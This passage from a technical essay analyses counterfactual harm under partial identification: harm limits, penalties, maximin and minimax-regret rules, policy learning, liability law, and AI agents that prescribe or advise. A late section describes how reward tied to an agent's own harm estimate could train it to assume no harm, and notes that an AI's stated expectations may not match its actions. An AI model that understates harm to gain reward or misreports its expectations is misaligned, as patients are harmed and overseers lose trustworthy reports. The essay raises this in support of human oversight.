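The assumption doesn't help the hospital, because it sets H to zero. For the judge, it makes the penalty for harm to the public computable and nonzero. If supervision never makes anyone offend, the share of defendants who would offend if released but not if supervised is the difference between the two offense rates, 45% − 40% = 5%. But this is the last row of the table, and it leads to the wrong decision if 20% of defendants would offend only under supervision.

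### Could someone who holds "do no harm" accept additivity?

Koch and colleagues identify the preference that additivity expresses, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual correlation. This axiom requires a decision-maker to be indifferent between two situations with the same action, the same characteristics and the same distribution of each potential outcome taken alone, even if the outcomes pair up differently within people. Some additive utility represents a decision-maker's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

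This is weaker than the axiom that separated the two camps earlier, which makes all counterfactual outcomes irrelevant. For example, 80% of treated patients might recover in each of two towns, where half would have recovered anyway in the first town and nobody would have in the second. Someone who accepts only the weaker axiom may think the drug did more good in the second town. But the weaker axiom still requires indifference between treatment 1 and treatment 2, because the recovery rate with treatment is the same for both, and so is the rate without treatment.

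Anyone who takes "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one cannot accept the axiom. Under Koch and Imai's condition for two options, an additive loss has to favour treatment equally strongly in a population where half the patients survive and half die regardless of treatment, and in a population where treatment saves half and kills the other half.

Other readings of the maxim fit better. A doctor who thinks it means sparing people needless treatment can use the charge r. A doctor who thinks it means avoiding interventionist harm needs only average outcomes. Someone who doubts there is any fact about the pairing has no reason to care about it. Koch and colleagues quote Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint that basing policy on counterfactuals "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics".

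The doctor will never learn how the outcomes pair up, but that is no reason for her to accept the axiom, because she still cares about the pairing. If a biologist told her which drug was treatment 1, she would choose it, whereas someone who accepted the axiom would have no reason to.

### Ranking policies and meeting a threshold

So far the agent has only had to find the better option, and differences in risk are enough for that. To apply a constraint, such as a rule that a treatment may harm at most 5% of patients, it needs to know the level of risk for each option. Adding the same amount to the loss of every option never changes which is best, but it can push all of them over a limit.

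Regret, as statisticians use the term, is the best outcome the patient could have had minus the outcome the patient got, or max(Y0, Y1) − Y. If the hospital treats everybody, its average regret is H, because only harmed patients would have done better without the drug. If it treats nobody, its average regret is B, the share of patients whom the drug would have saved. Since B = H + 0.3, treating everybody always has 0.3 less regret. Regret is an additive loss with max(Y0, Y1) as its intercept, so the data show which policy has less of it. But they don't identify whether the average regret from treating everybody is 0, as with treatment 1, or 0.1, as with treatment 2, so nobody could check a 5% limit on it.

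Koch and Imai prove that the data determine the level of risk for every policy if and only if the loss is additive with no intercept. The condition must now hold for each decision separately, so that ℓ(d; 0, 0) + ℓ(d; 1, 1) = ℓ(d; 1, 0) + ℓ(d; 0, 1). With two options and two outcomes, fewer of the eight loss values can then be chosen freely.

| Loss | Values free to choose | What unconfounded data determine |
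|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual loss | 8 | Neither rankings nor levels in general |
| Additive | 7 | Differences in risk between policies |
| Additive with no intercept | 6 | Differences and levels |
| Ordinary | 4 | Differences and levels |

A limit on H fails the condition, because the loss from treating is 1 for a harmed patient and 0 for the other three types. The hospital could instead limit the share of patients who die on the drug, or the share who get it although they would have recovered without it. It can compute both shares, and neither can be smaller than H, so meeting a 5% limit on either would guarantee that the drug harms at most 5% of patients. But for both treatments the first share is 20% and the second is 50%, so a 5% limit on either would rule out both treatments, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

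## How a harm constraint can act on an interval

Suppose the hospital keeps its rule that a treatment may harm at most 5% of patients, and applies it to H itself. The trial puts H between 0 and 0.2 for the unlabelled drug. The limit of 0.05 lies inside that interval, so the trial does not show whether the drug meets the limit. The hospital, or a machine working under the same rule, still has to decide whether to treat the next patient.

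### Four readings of a 5% limit

The hospital could apply the limit to the highest value of H that fits its data, to the lowest, or to a single value that follows from an assumption. It could also ignore H and check only whether the drug lowers the recovery rate.

| Reading | What the hospital checks | Result for its drug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Highest possible H | 0.2 | Forbid |
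| Assumed pairing | H if the two outcomes are independent | 0.1 | Forbid |
| Best case | Lowest possible H | 0 | Permit |
| Average outcomes only | Change in the recovery rate | +0.3 | Permit |

The best-case reading limits only how far the average outcome can fall, although it sounds like a limit on harm to individuals. The lowest possible H is max(0, s0 − s1), which is at most 0.05 exactly when the recovery rate falls by no more than 5 percentage points. A drug that lowers recovery from 50% to 46% passes, although it harms at least 4% of patients. The average-outcome rule allows no fall, so it rejects that drug. Both rules permit any drug that raises the recovery rate, however many patients it might kill.

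The highest possible H is the smaller of s0 and 1 − s1, so the worst-case reading permits a treatment only if at most 5% of patients would recover without it or at least 95% recover with it. A drug that raises recovery from 10% to 90% fails because it could harm 10% of patients, even though it must save at least 80%. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's game of Russian roulette, the same reading forbids switching to the safer gun, since the switch could kill you with probability 1/7. Yet a drug that lowers recovery from 4% to zero passes, because it can't harm more than 4%. To reject such a drug, the limit must be combined with an objective, such as the average recovery rate.

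A prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of H, also gives the hospital a single number, the average of H. If every value from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely, the average is 0.1 and the drug fails. If the drug is equally likely to be treatment 1 or treatment 2, the average is 0.05, which just meets the limit, even though the drug has a 50% chance of harming twice as many patients as the rule allows. The hospital could instead require a 95% probability that H is at most 0.05, and the drug would then fail under either prior. A larger trial can't settle which prior is right, so two doctors with different priors could study the same results and still disagree about the drug.

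### A penalty instead of a limit

The agent could also subtract λ for each harmed patient, as in the objective V. Compared with no treatment, the drug then has a net value of 0.3 − λH per patient. At λ = 2, this is 0.3 if H is 0 and −0.1 if H is 0.2.

A maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The drug's worst case is −0.1 and no treatment is worth 0, so the rule withholds the drug. It withholds the drug whenever λ is above 1.5, because the drug's worst case, 0.3 − 0.2λ, is then negative.

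A minimax-regret rule compares options by how far each could fall short of the best one. Regret here is the difference between options for the whole population, whereas in the previous section it was the difference between outcomes for each patient. Suppose the hospital gives the drug with probability p.

| | If H = 0 | If H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of the drug | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Better option | Drug | No drug |
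| Regret from never giving it | 0.3 | 0 |
| Regret from always giving it | 0 | 0.1 |
| Regret from giving it with probability p | 0.3(1 − p) | 0.1p |

Raising p lowers the regret in the first column and increases it in the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 0.3(1 − p) = 0.1p gives p = 0.75, with a regret of 0.075 in either case. Values of H between the two ends give less regret, because the net value is linear in H. So the hospital gives the drug to three patients in four, chosen by lottery. For any λ above 1.5, the same steps give p = 1.5/λ.

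| λ | Net value of the drug | Maximin | Equal odds for every H | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Give it | Give it | Give it to everyone |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Withhold it | Give it | Give it to 75% |
| 5 | −0.7 to 0.3 | Withhold it | Withhold it | Give it to 30% |

*Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows that Bayesian, maximin and minimax-regret rules generally give different answers when data leave the true state partly unknown. If either treatment could be better, the minimax-regret rule gives each treatment to some people.

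Maximin can be even more cautious than it is in the table. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of problems, a maximin decision-maker may as well ignore all data. For example, a hospital that chooses its plan before the trial can guarantee a net value of zero by never giving the drug. Any plan that gives the drug after a good trial result would occasionally give a deadly drug after a lucky result, so its worst case is below zero. The maximin rule in the table avoids this only because it treats the recovery rates as certain. Montiel Olea and colleagues also find that when the data leave enough unknown, every minimax-regret rule sometimes randomises.

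A lottery may be hard to defend to the patients who lose it, so a hospital might insist on treating similar patients alike. Under the minimax-regret rule, it would then give everyone the drug, because its maximum regret is 0.1 from giving the drug and 0.3 from withholding it. This is the same as evaluating the drug at the midpoint of the interval, H = 0.1, so the hospital would stop giving it at λ = 3.

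### Rules for individual patients

Hospitals usually know something about each patient and can decide group by group. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) works out how to do this when causing a death counts for more than failing to prevent one. It counts each life saved as a gain of u_g and each life taken as a loss of u_l. The penalty with λ = 2 corresponds to u_g = 1 and u_l = 3, because a death that the drug causes counts as one life lost plus a penalty of two.

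The pairing of outcomes affects this utility, but its worst case depends only on recovery rates, so the hospital can estimate the worst case from data. If s0 + s1 is at least 1 and the treatment itself costs nothing, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with never treating gives the drug when

s1 ≥ (u_g/u_l) × s0 + (u_l − u_g)/u_l

For the hospital's drug, the required recovery rate is 0.5/3 + 2/3 = 0.83, so a rate of 0.80 is not enough. The minimax-regret version lowers the requirement to 0.75, so the drug passes. Both results match the calculations above.

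Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Of the 5,735 intensive-care patients in the records, 2,184 had the procedure. On average, the procedure seems to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, but it may lead to life-saving treatment for some patients. With u_g fixed at 1, they vary u_l from 0.5 to 2 and learn a simple decision tree for each value.

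| Rule | Patients it might harm, at most | Patients it might fail to save, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Use the procedure on almost everyone | 30% | Almost none |
| Weigh both errors equally | 6% | Over 18% |
| Use it on almost no one | Almost none | 25% |

The middle rule has the lowest expected mortality of the three. A worst-case limit of 5% would narrowly exclude it, and the more cautious rules that pass have higher expected mortality. This assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. Doctors may well have used the procedure on patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody wrote down.

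Ben-Michael and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew how each person's potential outcomes pair up. The true regret of their rule fell as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000, but then leveled off above zero when the two errors had different weights.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, instead look for the treatment rule with the highest reward among those that keep the share of people harmed below a limit. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a limit is closely related to a penalty on harm, since each limit corresponds to some ratio of u_l to u_g.

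*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) deals with the errors that come from small samples. It starts with a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average outcome would treat everybody. For each new person, the paper's method instead tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them, and treats them only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

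Past data can't show directly who was harmed, so the method substitutes either treated people who did badly or untreated people who did well, whichever gives the sharper substitute. In a randomised experiment, this keeps the probability of harming the next person below the chosen limit for any sample size, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. Jin and Egami test the method in simulations and apply it to an AI system designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The simulations are the stronger check on the harm rate, because in real data nobody can count the people the system harmed.

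The guarantee limits harm as a share of all people, not of those treated. Treating each person with a probability equal to the limit would satisfy it, though Jin and Egami reject this as wasteful. The hospital could treat even more people by giving its drug to a random 25% of patients, which harms at most 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of everyone. Each patient who gets the drug would still face a risk of up to 20%. If the limit is meant to protect the people who take the drug, it has to apply to them alone, and treating fewer people at random then doesn't help meet it.

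### Who should get the treatment first

If a limit on harm prevents the hospital from treating everybody, the hospital has to choose whom to treat. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, maximise the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm below a limit. They score each group by dividing the average gain from treating it by the most harm the treatment could do to that group. The hospital then treats groups from the highest score down until their combined worst-case harm reaches the limit.

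The hospital's drug scores 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The maximin rule stops giving the drug when λ reaches this value, because the gain then equals the penalty for the worst possible harm. A group that the drug can't harm has an infinite score, so in Mueller and Pearl's example, women would get the drug before men.

In one example from Scauda and colleagues, switching treatments raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 percentage points versus 40, but the switch could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with at most 5% of the second group. Dividing each gain by the largest possible harm gives scores of 3.3 and 8, so the second group gets priority.

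Suppose the drug is treatment 2 and the hospital uses the earlier blood test for robustness, which is right 90% of the time. Among patients who test negative, the drug raises recovery from 10% to 80% and could harm at most 10%. They make up half of all patients, so treating them all could harm at most 5% of all patients, which is exactly the limit. Patients who test positive do worse on the drug, so they don't get it. Overall recovery is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 85%, compared with 80% if the hospital treated everybody. Under this plan, the drug actually harms 1% of patients.

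If the drug is treatment 1, the same limit leads to more deaths. The hospital again treats only patients who test negative, 64% of whom recover, and 77% of all patients recover. If it had treated everyone, 80% would have recovered and the drug would have harmed nobody.

With more than two treatments, Scauda and colleagues find that groups should often move straight to the best treatment for them. This holds if that treatment is at least as likely as the others to reach each level of success. Otherwise, an intermediate treatment can be better. In their counterexample, 30% of untreated people score 2 and the rest score 0. One treatment gives everybody a 1, and another gives 60% a 2 and the rest a 0. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but could do 0.6 points of harm per person, compared with 0.3 for the first. With a harm limit of 0.3, the hospital does better by giving everybody the first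 treatment, for an average of 1, than by giving half of them the second, for an average of 0.9.

Scauda and colleagues also reanalyse I-SPY2, a trial of breast cancer drugs given before surgery. The data cover 987 patients in ten arms, and the outcome is whether the cancer disappeared completely. They consider 24 combinations of tumour subtype and treatment for which another arm seems to work better, and rank them by how urgently the treatment should change. The rankings by average gain and by worst-case score have a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation rises to 0.83 if they assume that patients who do well on one treatment tend to do at least as well as others on another.

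Ranking by average gain puts one combination first, patients with triple-negative tumours on the control treatment. Only 19% of them responded completely, compared with 66% on the drug pembrolizumab. Ranking by the worst-case score puts three combinations in the top tier. The data can't support a precise ranking. In simulations with groups of the same sizes, the method finds only about half of the combinations that truly belong in the top three or top six. The trial also changed its assignment probabilities as results came in, so the raw rates may not reflect the treatments' effects. Scauda and colleagues warn against using the ranking as clinical advice.

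### When finer decisions go wrong

Deciding group by group can backfire when even the average effects are uncertain. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, describes a paradox with three steps:

1. An analyst who makes individual decisions and doesn't worry about hidden confounding runs an ordinary regression and gets the right answer.
2. An analyst who does worry about hidden confounding, but makes one decision for the whole population, uses bounds on the average effect and also gets the right answer.
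3. An analyst who makes individual decisions and worries about hidden confounding gets the wrong answer for a subgroup.

For example, suppose there are two equally large groups, and the data put a drug's effect on recovery between −30 and +20 percentage points in group A and between +40 and +60 in group B. The average effect over both groups is then between +5 and +40, so treating everybody is better than treating nobody. A maximin analyst who decides group by group withholds the drug from group A, because its effect there could be as low as −30. If the true effect in group A is +10, this is a mistake that an analyst choosing only between treating everybody and treating nobody would have avoided.

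The finer analysis gives a better guarantee. Treating only group B raises recovery by at least 20 points on average, whereas treating everybody guarantees an increase of only 5. But a better guarantee doesn't always lead to a better result. Cui concludes that, under partial identification, a decision rule can be best by a particular criterion but not in every sense.

### Paying for information before acting

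The hospital could gather more information before deciding whether to give the drug. The value of that information depends on whether it could change the decision.

Suppose the drug is equally likely to be treatment 1 or treatment 2, and λ is 5. The drug's net value is 0.3 if it is treatment 1 and −0.2 if it is treatment 2. The average is 0.05, so without further information a hospital gives the drug. If the hospital could learn which treatment the drug is, it would give only treatment 1, for an average of 0.15. The information is therefore worth 0.1 per patient, as much as ten extra recoveries among 100 patients. At λ = 2, treatment 2 has a net value of 0.1, so the hospital gives the drug in either case and the information is worth nothing.

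At λ = 2, with H anywhere from 0 to 0.2, learning H is worth up to 0.075 per patient under the minimax-regret rule, because that is the regret it would avoid. Under the maximin rule it is worth nothing, because in the worst case H is 0.2 and the rule would still withhold the drug.

The perfect robustness test, by contrast, would let the hospital treat only patients whom neither drug can harm. That would save at least 30% of all patients, so even a hospital following the maximin rule would pay for the test.

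We can work out how much each test helps under a worst-case limit of 5%. Suppose the hospital repeats its trial with the test, then treats groups in order of their priority scores. If the limit doesn't allow the hospital to treat everyone in a group, a lottery decides who gets the drug. The table shows the share of all patients who recover.

| What the hospital measures | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
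|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, or more patients in the same trial | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Robustness, right 90% of the time | 77% | 85% |
| Robustness, always right | 80% | 90% |
| Resistance to treatment 1 | 80% | 57.5% |
| Allergy to treatment 2 | 57.5% | 90% |

The resistance test is useful here even though it doesn't narrow the interval for H. Every patient without resistance recovers on treatment 1, so the hospital can treat all of them safely, and the resistant patients gain nothing from the drug.

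Developing a test also takes time, and if the hospital withholds the drug from 1,000 patients in the meantime, about 300 fewer of them will recover. The lottery that gives the drug to a quarter of patients is a compromise that keeps the worst-case harm at 5% of all patients. Because it assigns the drug at random, it can also serve as the trial that evaluates the test.

The choice of reading also affects whether anyone wants a test. A manufacturer gains by finding out whom its drug can't harm under the worst-case reading, but may gain by not looking under the best-case reading. For example, Treatment 2 passes a best-case limit of 5% without a test, but the perfect robustness test would raise the lowest possible H to 0.1 and get the drug banned for general use.

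### What the default decides

Suppose the hospital already gives everyone the drug and is thinking of stopping. The drug is now the default, so stopping harms patients who would recover on the drug and die without it. The share of such patients is B = 0.3 + H, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Under all four readings of the limit, the hospital may not stop. Under the worst-case reading, the hospital may therefore neither start nor stop giving the drug.

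The same thing happens if treatment 1 and treatment 2 both have a recovery rate of 80%. Switching from either to the other could harm up to 20% of patients, so the worst-case reading forbids the switch in both directions and keeps whichever drug was in use first. If that is treatment 2, patients stay on a drug that kills some people who would have lived without treatment.

Maximin also depends on an even less visible choice, which is the option given a value of zero. The calculation above gave that value to no treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that we can give it to the drug instead, without changing the gains and losses from treating each type of patient. Withholding the drug is then worth 2H − 0.3, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.1. Its worst case is below zero, so maximin now gives the drug, even though harm has the same definition and λ is still 2. Minimax regret gives the drug to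 75% of patients on both scales because it uses only differences between options. This is a good reason to prefer it to maximin when nobody can justify a particular zero point.

Scauda and colleagues measure harm against the policy already in place. That suits a health service with established treatments, but it is less convincing when the existing policy is bad or nobody chose it deliberately. A rule based only on average outcomes doesn't favor the existing policy, except when it has to break a tie.

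### Who has to prove what

Courts face the same problem when a patient dies after taking the hospital's drug and the clinical trial data allow any probability of necessity between 0 and 1. They have to rule without an exact number, so the law determines who loses when there isn't one. Normally the person who sues must prove that the product caused the injury. The patient's family would lose, because the data are compatible with a probability of zero.

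The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps this starting point but shifts part of the burden. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts must presume a causal link in two situations. In the first, the claimant has shown that the product is defective and that the injury is of a kind that typically fits the defect. In the second, technical or scientific complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The preamble's examples of such difficulty include proving the link between a medicine and an illness, and cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

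Suppose a court has found the hospital's drug defective and the deaths are consistent with the defect. The manufacturer now has to show that the drug probably didn't cause a given death. It can't show this from the clinical trial data either, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Per 100 treated patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths that the drug caused | 0 | 10 |
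| Compensated if the family must prove the link | 0 | 0 |
| Compensated if the court presumes the link | 20 | 20 |

Neither rule is right for treatment 2, and the presumption is wrong about every death on treatment 1. But the manufacturer is better able than a patient's family to find out who is allergic to its drug, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

A limit on H that applies before anyone acts also determines who has the burden of proof. Under the best-case reading, critics must prove that a drug does too much harm, while under the worst-case reading, the manufacturer must prove that it doesn't. The directive falls between the two, since a claimant must establish something before the burden shifts. A hospital could do something similar by permitting a drug until some group does worse on it, then applying the worst-case reading until the manufacturer shows that the harm is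 below the limit.

The 90% accurate blood test shows how this would work. Patients who test positive do worse on treatment 2 than without it, so the burden would shift and the hospital would no longer give treatment 2 to everyone. No group does worse on treatment 1, so the hospital would keep using it. Without the test, the rule would permit both drugs. The manufacturer of treatment 2 would not want to run the test, so the hospital or a regulator would have to pay for it.

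## Judging an AI agent's causal contribution, before and after it acts

A hospital that lets an AI agent prescribe the drug has to judge the agent over thousands of decisions. If the agent treats 1,000 patients, the expected number harmed is between 0 and 200, and the expected number saved is between 300 and 500. Whatever the harm rate, about 300 more patients will recover than if none had taken the drug.

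Chance matters less as the numbers grow, but the range due to the unknown pairing of outcomes grows in proportion to them. The middle two columns give approximate 95% ranges for a harm rate of 0.1.

| Patients treated | Extra recoveries | Harmed, if H is 0.1 | Harmed, if H is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 to 340 | 81 to 119 | 0 to 200 |
| 100,000 | 29,600 to 30,400 | 9,810 to 10,190 | 0 to 20,000 |

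Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 patients a different drug, and each drug is equally likely to have a harm rate of 0 or 0.2, independently of the others. The agent will harm about 100 patients. If it gives them all the same drug, it will harm either nobody or about 200. Likewise, when an agent applies one policy to everybody, a mistake about the pairing doesn't average out.

A cap on total harm soon stops the agent. If it may harm at most 50 people, the only way to be sure is to stop after the 50th death on the drug, because any of those deaths might be due to it. The agent would then stop after about 250 patients and 75 extra recoveries, even if the drug is treatment 1 and has harmed nobody.

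### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for harm

Some agents also make a series of decisions about the same person, such as adjusting a patient's HIV drugs every month. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the actions that bring the most reward over such a series. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for harm. In its opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than they would on medication. Choosing surgery first and medication second gives 29 and halves the harm.

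The method covers several actions, ordered by severity or cost, and compares each with a default reference action. The harm rate at each step is the probability, given the patient's current condition, that the immediate outcome is worse than it would have been under the reference action. The agent's reward is the outcome minus β times this rate, so β plays the same role as λ.

To calculate the harm rate, they assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. They also assume a copula with a correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes. For normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

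Φ((r0 − r1) / σ), with σ = √(σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1)

Here r0 and r1 are the average outcomes under the reference action and the chosen action, σ0 and σ1 are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If an action raises the average by 1 point and both standard deviations are 2 points, the harm rate depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
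|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 40% | 36% | 31% | 13% | 0% |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't identify ρ, and they recommend trying a range of values.

The algorithm first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard method, to the adjusted records. This method repeatedly fits a function that predicts the total reward from taking an action now and the best actions afterwards, each time using the latest predictions for the later steps. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Other learning algorithms can also use the adjusted records.

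Li and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one in reward and in harm. The proof assumes that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one as the data grow. If ρ is wrong, the estimate approaches a wrong value.

In simulations, their policy had the lowest harm of the four they compared and the second-highest outcome. They also applied the method to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly measurements each. These are the results for β = 5:

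| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm-aware, ρ = 0 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Harm-aware, ρ = 0.5 | 5.09 | 10.9% |
| Harm-aware, ρ = 1 | 5.25 | 11.3% |

They call the outcomes comparable, although the harm-aware policies score 13% to 16% lower. The figures are also a weak test of the assumption about ρ. The policy that ignores harm has a rate of 26.8% at every ρ, but the formula should give a different rate for each ρ. Either the rate was calculated with a single fixed ρ or the figures contain an error.

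The penalty also misses delayed harm. Suppose a drug helps this month but leaves the patient with a resistant virus next month. The resistance worsens later outcomes and so reduces the agent's total reward. But next month's penalty compares actions only for a patient who already has the resistant virus, so it never includes the harm of causing the resistance.

### Capping the harm from decision support

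Many AI systems advise a person instead of acting themselves. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require the expert to choose from it. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but a doctor who would have made the right diagnosis alone cannot make it if the list leaves it out.

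They start from the expert's unaided answer and ask whether the system would have made it worse, which lets a hospital estimate the harm before using the system. Richens and colleagues start from the answer given with the system. Averaged over cases, both approaches give the same harm rate, which is the share of cases where the expert would be right alone and wrong with the system's list.

To estimate this harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never turns an expert's success into a failure as long as the right answer stays on it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the expert would be right alone and the list omits the right answer. The hospital can count these cases by running the system on past cases that experts judged alone. But no experiment can test the assumption, because that would require the same expert to answer the same case twice, with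 different lists but otherwise under the same conditions.

An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that shortening the list in this way never lowers the experts' success rate, but this assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose experts working alone are right in 77 of 100 cases. The list omits the right answer in 5 cases, 3 of which the experts would have got right.

| What the hospital relies on | Cases harmed per 100 |
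|---|---|
| Shorter lists never cause an individual failure | 3 |
| Shorter lists never lower the success rate | 3 to 24 |
| A trial in which experts are right in 90 of the 95 cases where the list contains the answer | 3 to 8 |

The 24 comes from adding 21 possible harms among the 95 cases where the list contains the answer. Experts fail in 21 of those cases alone and in at most 21 with the list. In the worst case, they would have got every case they fail with the list right alone. Straitouri and colleagues report that the range is often wide in practice. A trial narrows it in this example, but requires letting experts use the system.

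They cap the harm by adjusting the length of the lists. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, they choose the shortest lists that would have caused harm in at most 9 of them. Under the stronger assumption, the chance of harm in the next case is at most 1%, if that case comes from the same source as the past ones.

In an experiment, people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. Every system that shortened the list of categories did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit. These findings don't depend on the untestable assumption, because that assumption gives the lowest possible harm rate.

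The hospital would need more data to establish a minimum like this for its drug. The designers of a shortlist know one way it does harm, because they wrote the rule that stops experts from choosing an answer outside it.

### Inferring what an agent believes about harm

An agent may also have its own assumption about how outcomes pair up. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can learn about such assumptions from an agent's decisions and their results. They represent the agent by a structural causal model that would account for its behaviour and define its beliefs as the probabilities this model implies. They call an agent grounded if its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment.

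For the hospital's drug, grounding means the agent's model has the right recovery rates, 50% and 80%. It doesn't fix how outcomes with and without the drug pair up within each patient, so the agent's behaviour only bounds the harm it believes its decisions cause. The formula printed in the theorem gives 0.3 to 0.5, but this is the range for the share of patients who recover either way. The definition of harm in the proof gives the familiar range of 0 to 0.2.

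One agent might believe the drug is treatment 1, and another that it is treatment 2. If both simply maximise recoveries, they make the same predictions about recovery and prescribe the drug to the same patients, so an observer can't tell them apart.

An operator can infer a little more from a prescription if the agent penalises harm, because such an agent gives the drug only if λ times the harm rate it expects is below 0.3. If the operator knows that λ is 4, a prescription implies an expected harm rate below 0.075. If λ is unknown, the agent might expect no harm, or it might expect to harm 10% of patients and give harm little weight.

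The observer's range widens if the agent is only roughly grounded. If its recovery rates could each be wrong by 5 percentage points, the harm rate it expects could be anything from 0 to 0.25. An operator could ask the agent what harm rate it expects, but Bellot and colleagues caution that an AI system's answers may not match what it will do. Even an honest answer would reveal only the agent's assumption, which could be wrong.

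### Why feedback can't correct the assumption

Feedback can correct many of an agent's mistakes. If the agent expects 90% of treated patients to recover and only 80% do, a few hundred cases will reveal the error. But if it wrongly believes that the drug is treatment 1, its predictions will still match the results. As with the hospital's trial, more results would not correct the belief.

Training could favour the wrong assumption if the agent's reward depends on its own estimate of harm. At λ = 4, an agent that assumes no harm scores 0.3 for each patient it treats. An agent that assumes a harm rate of 0.1 would score −0.1 for treating, so it withholds the drug and scores 0. Training would therefore favour assuming no harm, whether or not the drug harms patients.

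Feedback can rule out an assumption outside the bounds, for example when a blood test reveals a group that does worse on the drug. People outside the training process have to set and inspect any assumption within the bounds. They may not know the true pairing either, but they can give reasons for their choice, such as biological evidence or a policy on who should bear the risk. They can also stop training from altering the estimate.

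For each type of decision, an operator could record the default, the bounds, the assumed harm rate and λ, and check whether the decision changes at either end of the bounds. At λ = 1, the agent should give the hospital's drug at both ends, so the assumed harm rate doesn't affect the decision. At λ = 4, it does, and somebody should have to approve the decision.

### How much credit a language model gets for a success

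After an agent has acted, people may ask whether it caused a particular result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with language models as well. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

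For one of the four people who succeeded with a language model, PN is now the probability that this person would have failed with the internet alone. The bounds work as before, with success in place of death, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative. RR, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, is 0.79, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is the failure rate without language models divided by the success rate with them, which is 0.934 / 0.052, or about 18, and is capped at 1. PN could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

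Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It estimates that language models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, which would make PN at least 0.30. But the 95% credible interval for that factor runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

| | RR (95% interval) | Lower bound on PN at the estimate | Lower bound on PN across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0 | 0 to 0.62 |
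| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 0.24 | 0 to 0.57 |
| Typical task, pooled model | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.30 | 0 to 0.62 |

So the data are compatible with language models being responsible for anywhere from none to most of the successes. The pooled analysis was also specified after the main results were known, which is another reason for caution. A much larger trial would narrow the interval for RR, but even if RR were exactly 1.42, PN could still be anything from 0.30 to 1 if success remained rare.

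The bounds are tighter when success is common. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, so PN is between 0.20 and 0.65. At most 44.7% would have failed without a language model, so it can't be responsible for every success. This range ignores sampling error, and the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

All of these figures use internet search as the default. If the person could have used another company's language model instead, PN for the model they used might be much lower, but the trial didn't compare individual models. It tested models available in mid-2025, so the ratios may differ for later ones.

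### Replaying an agent's run

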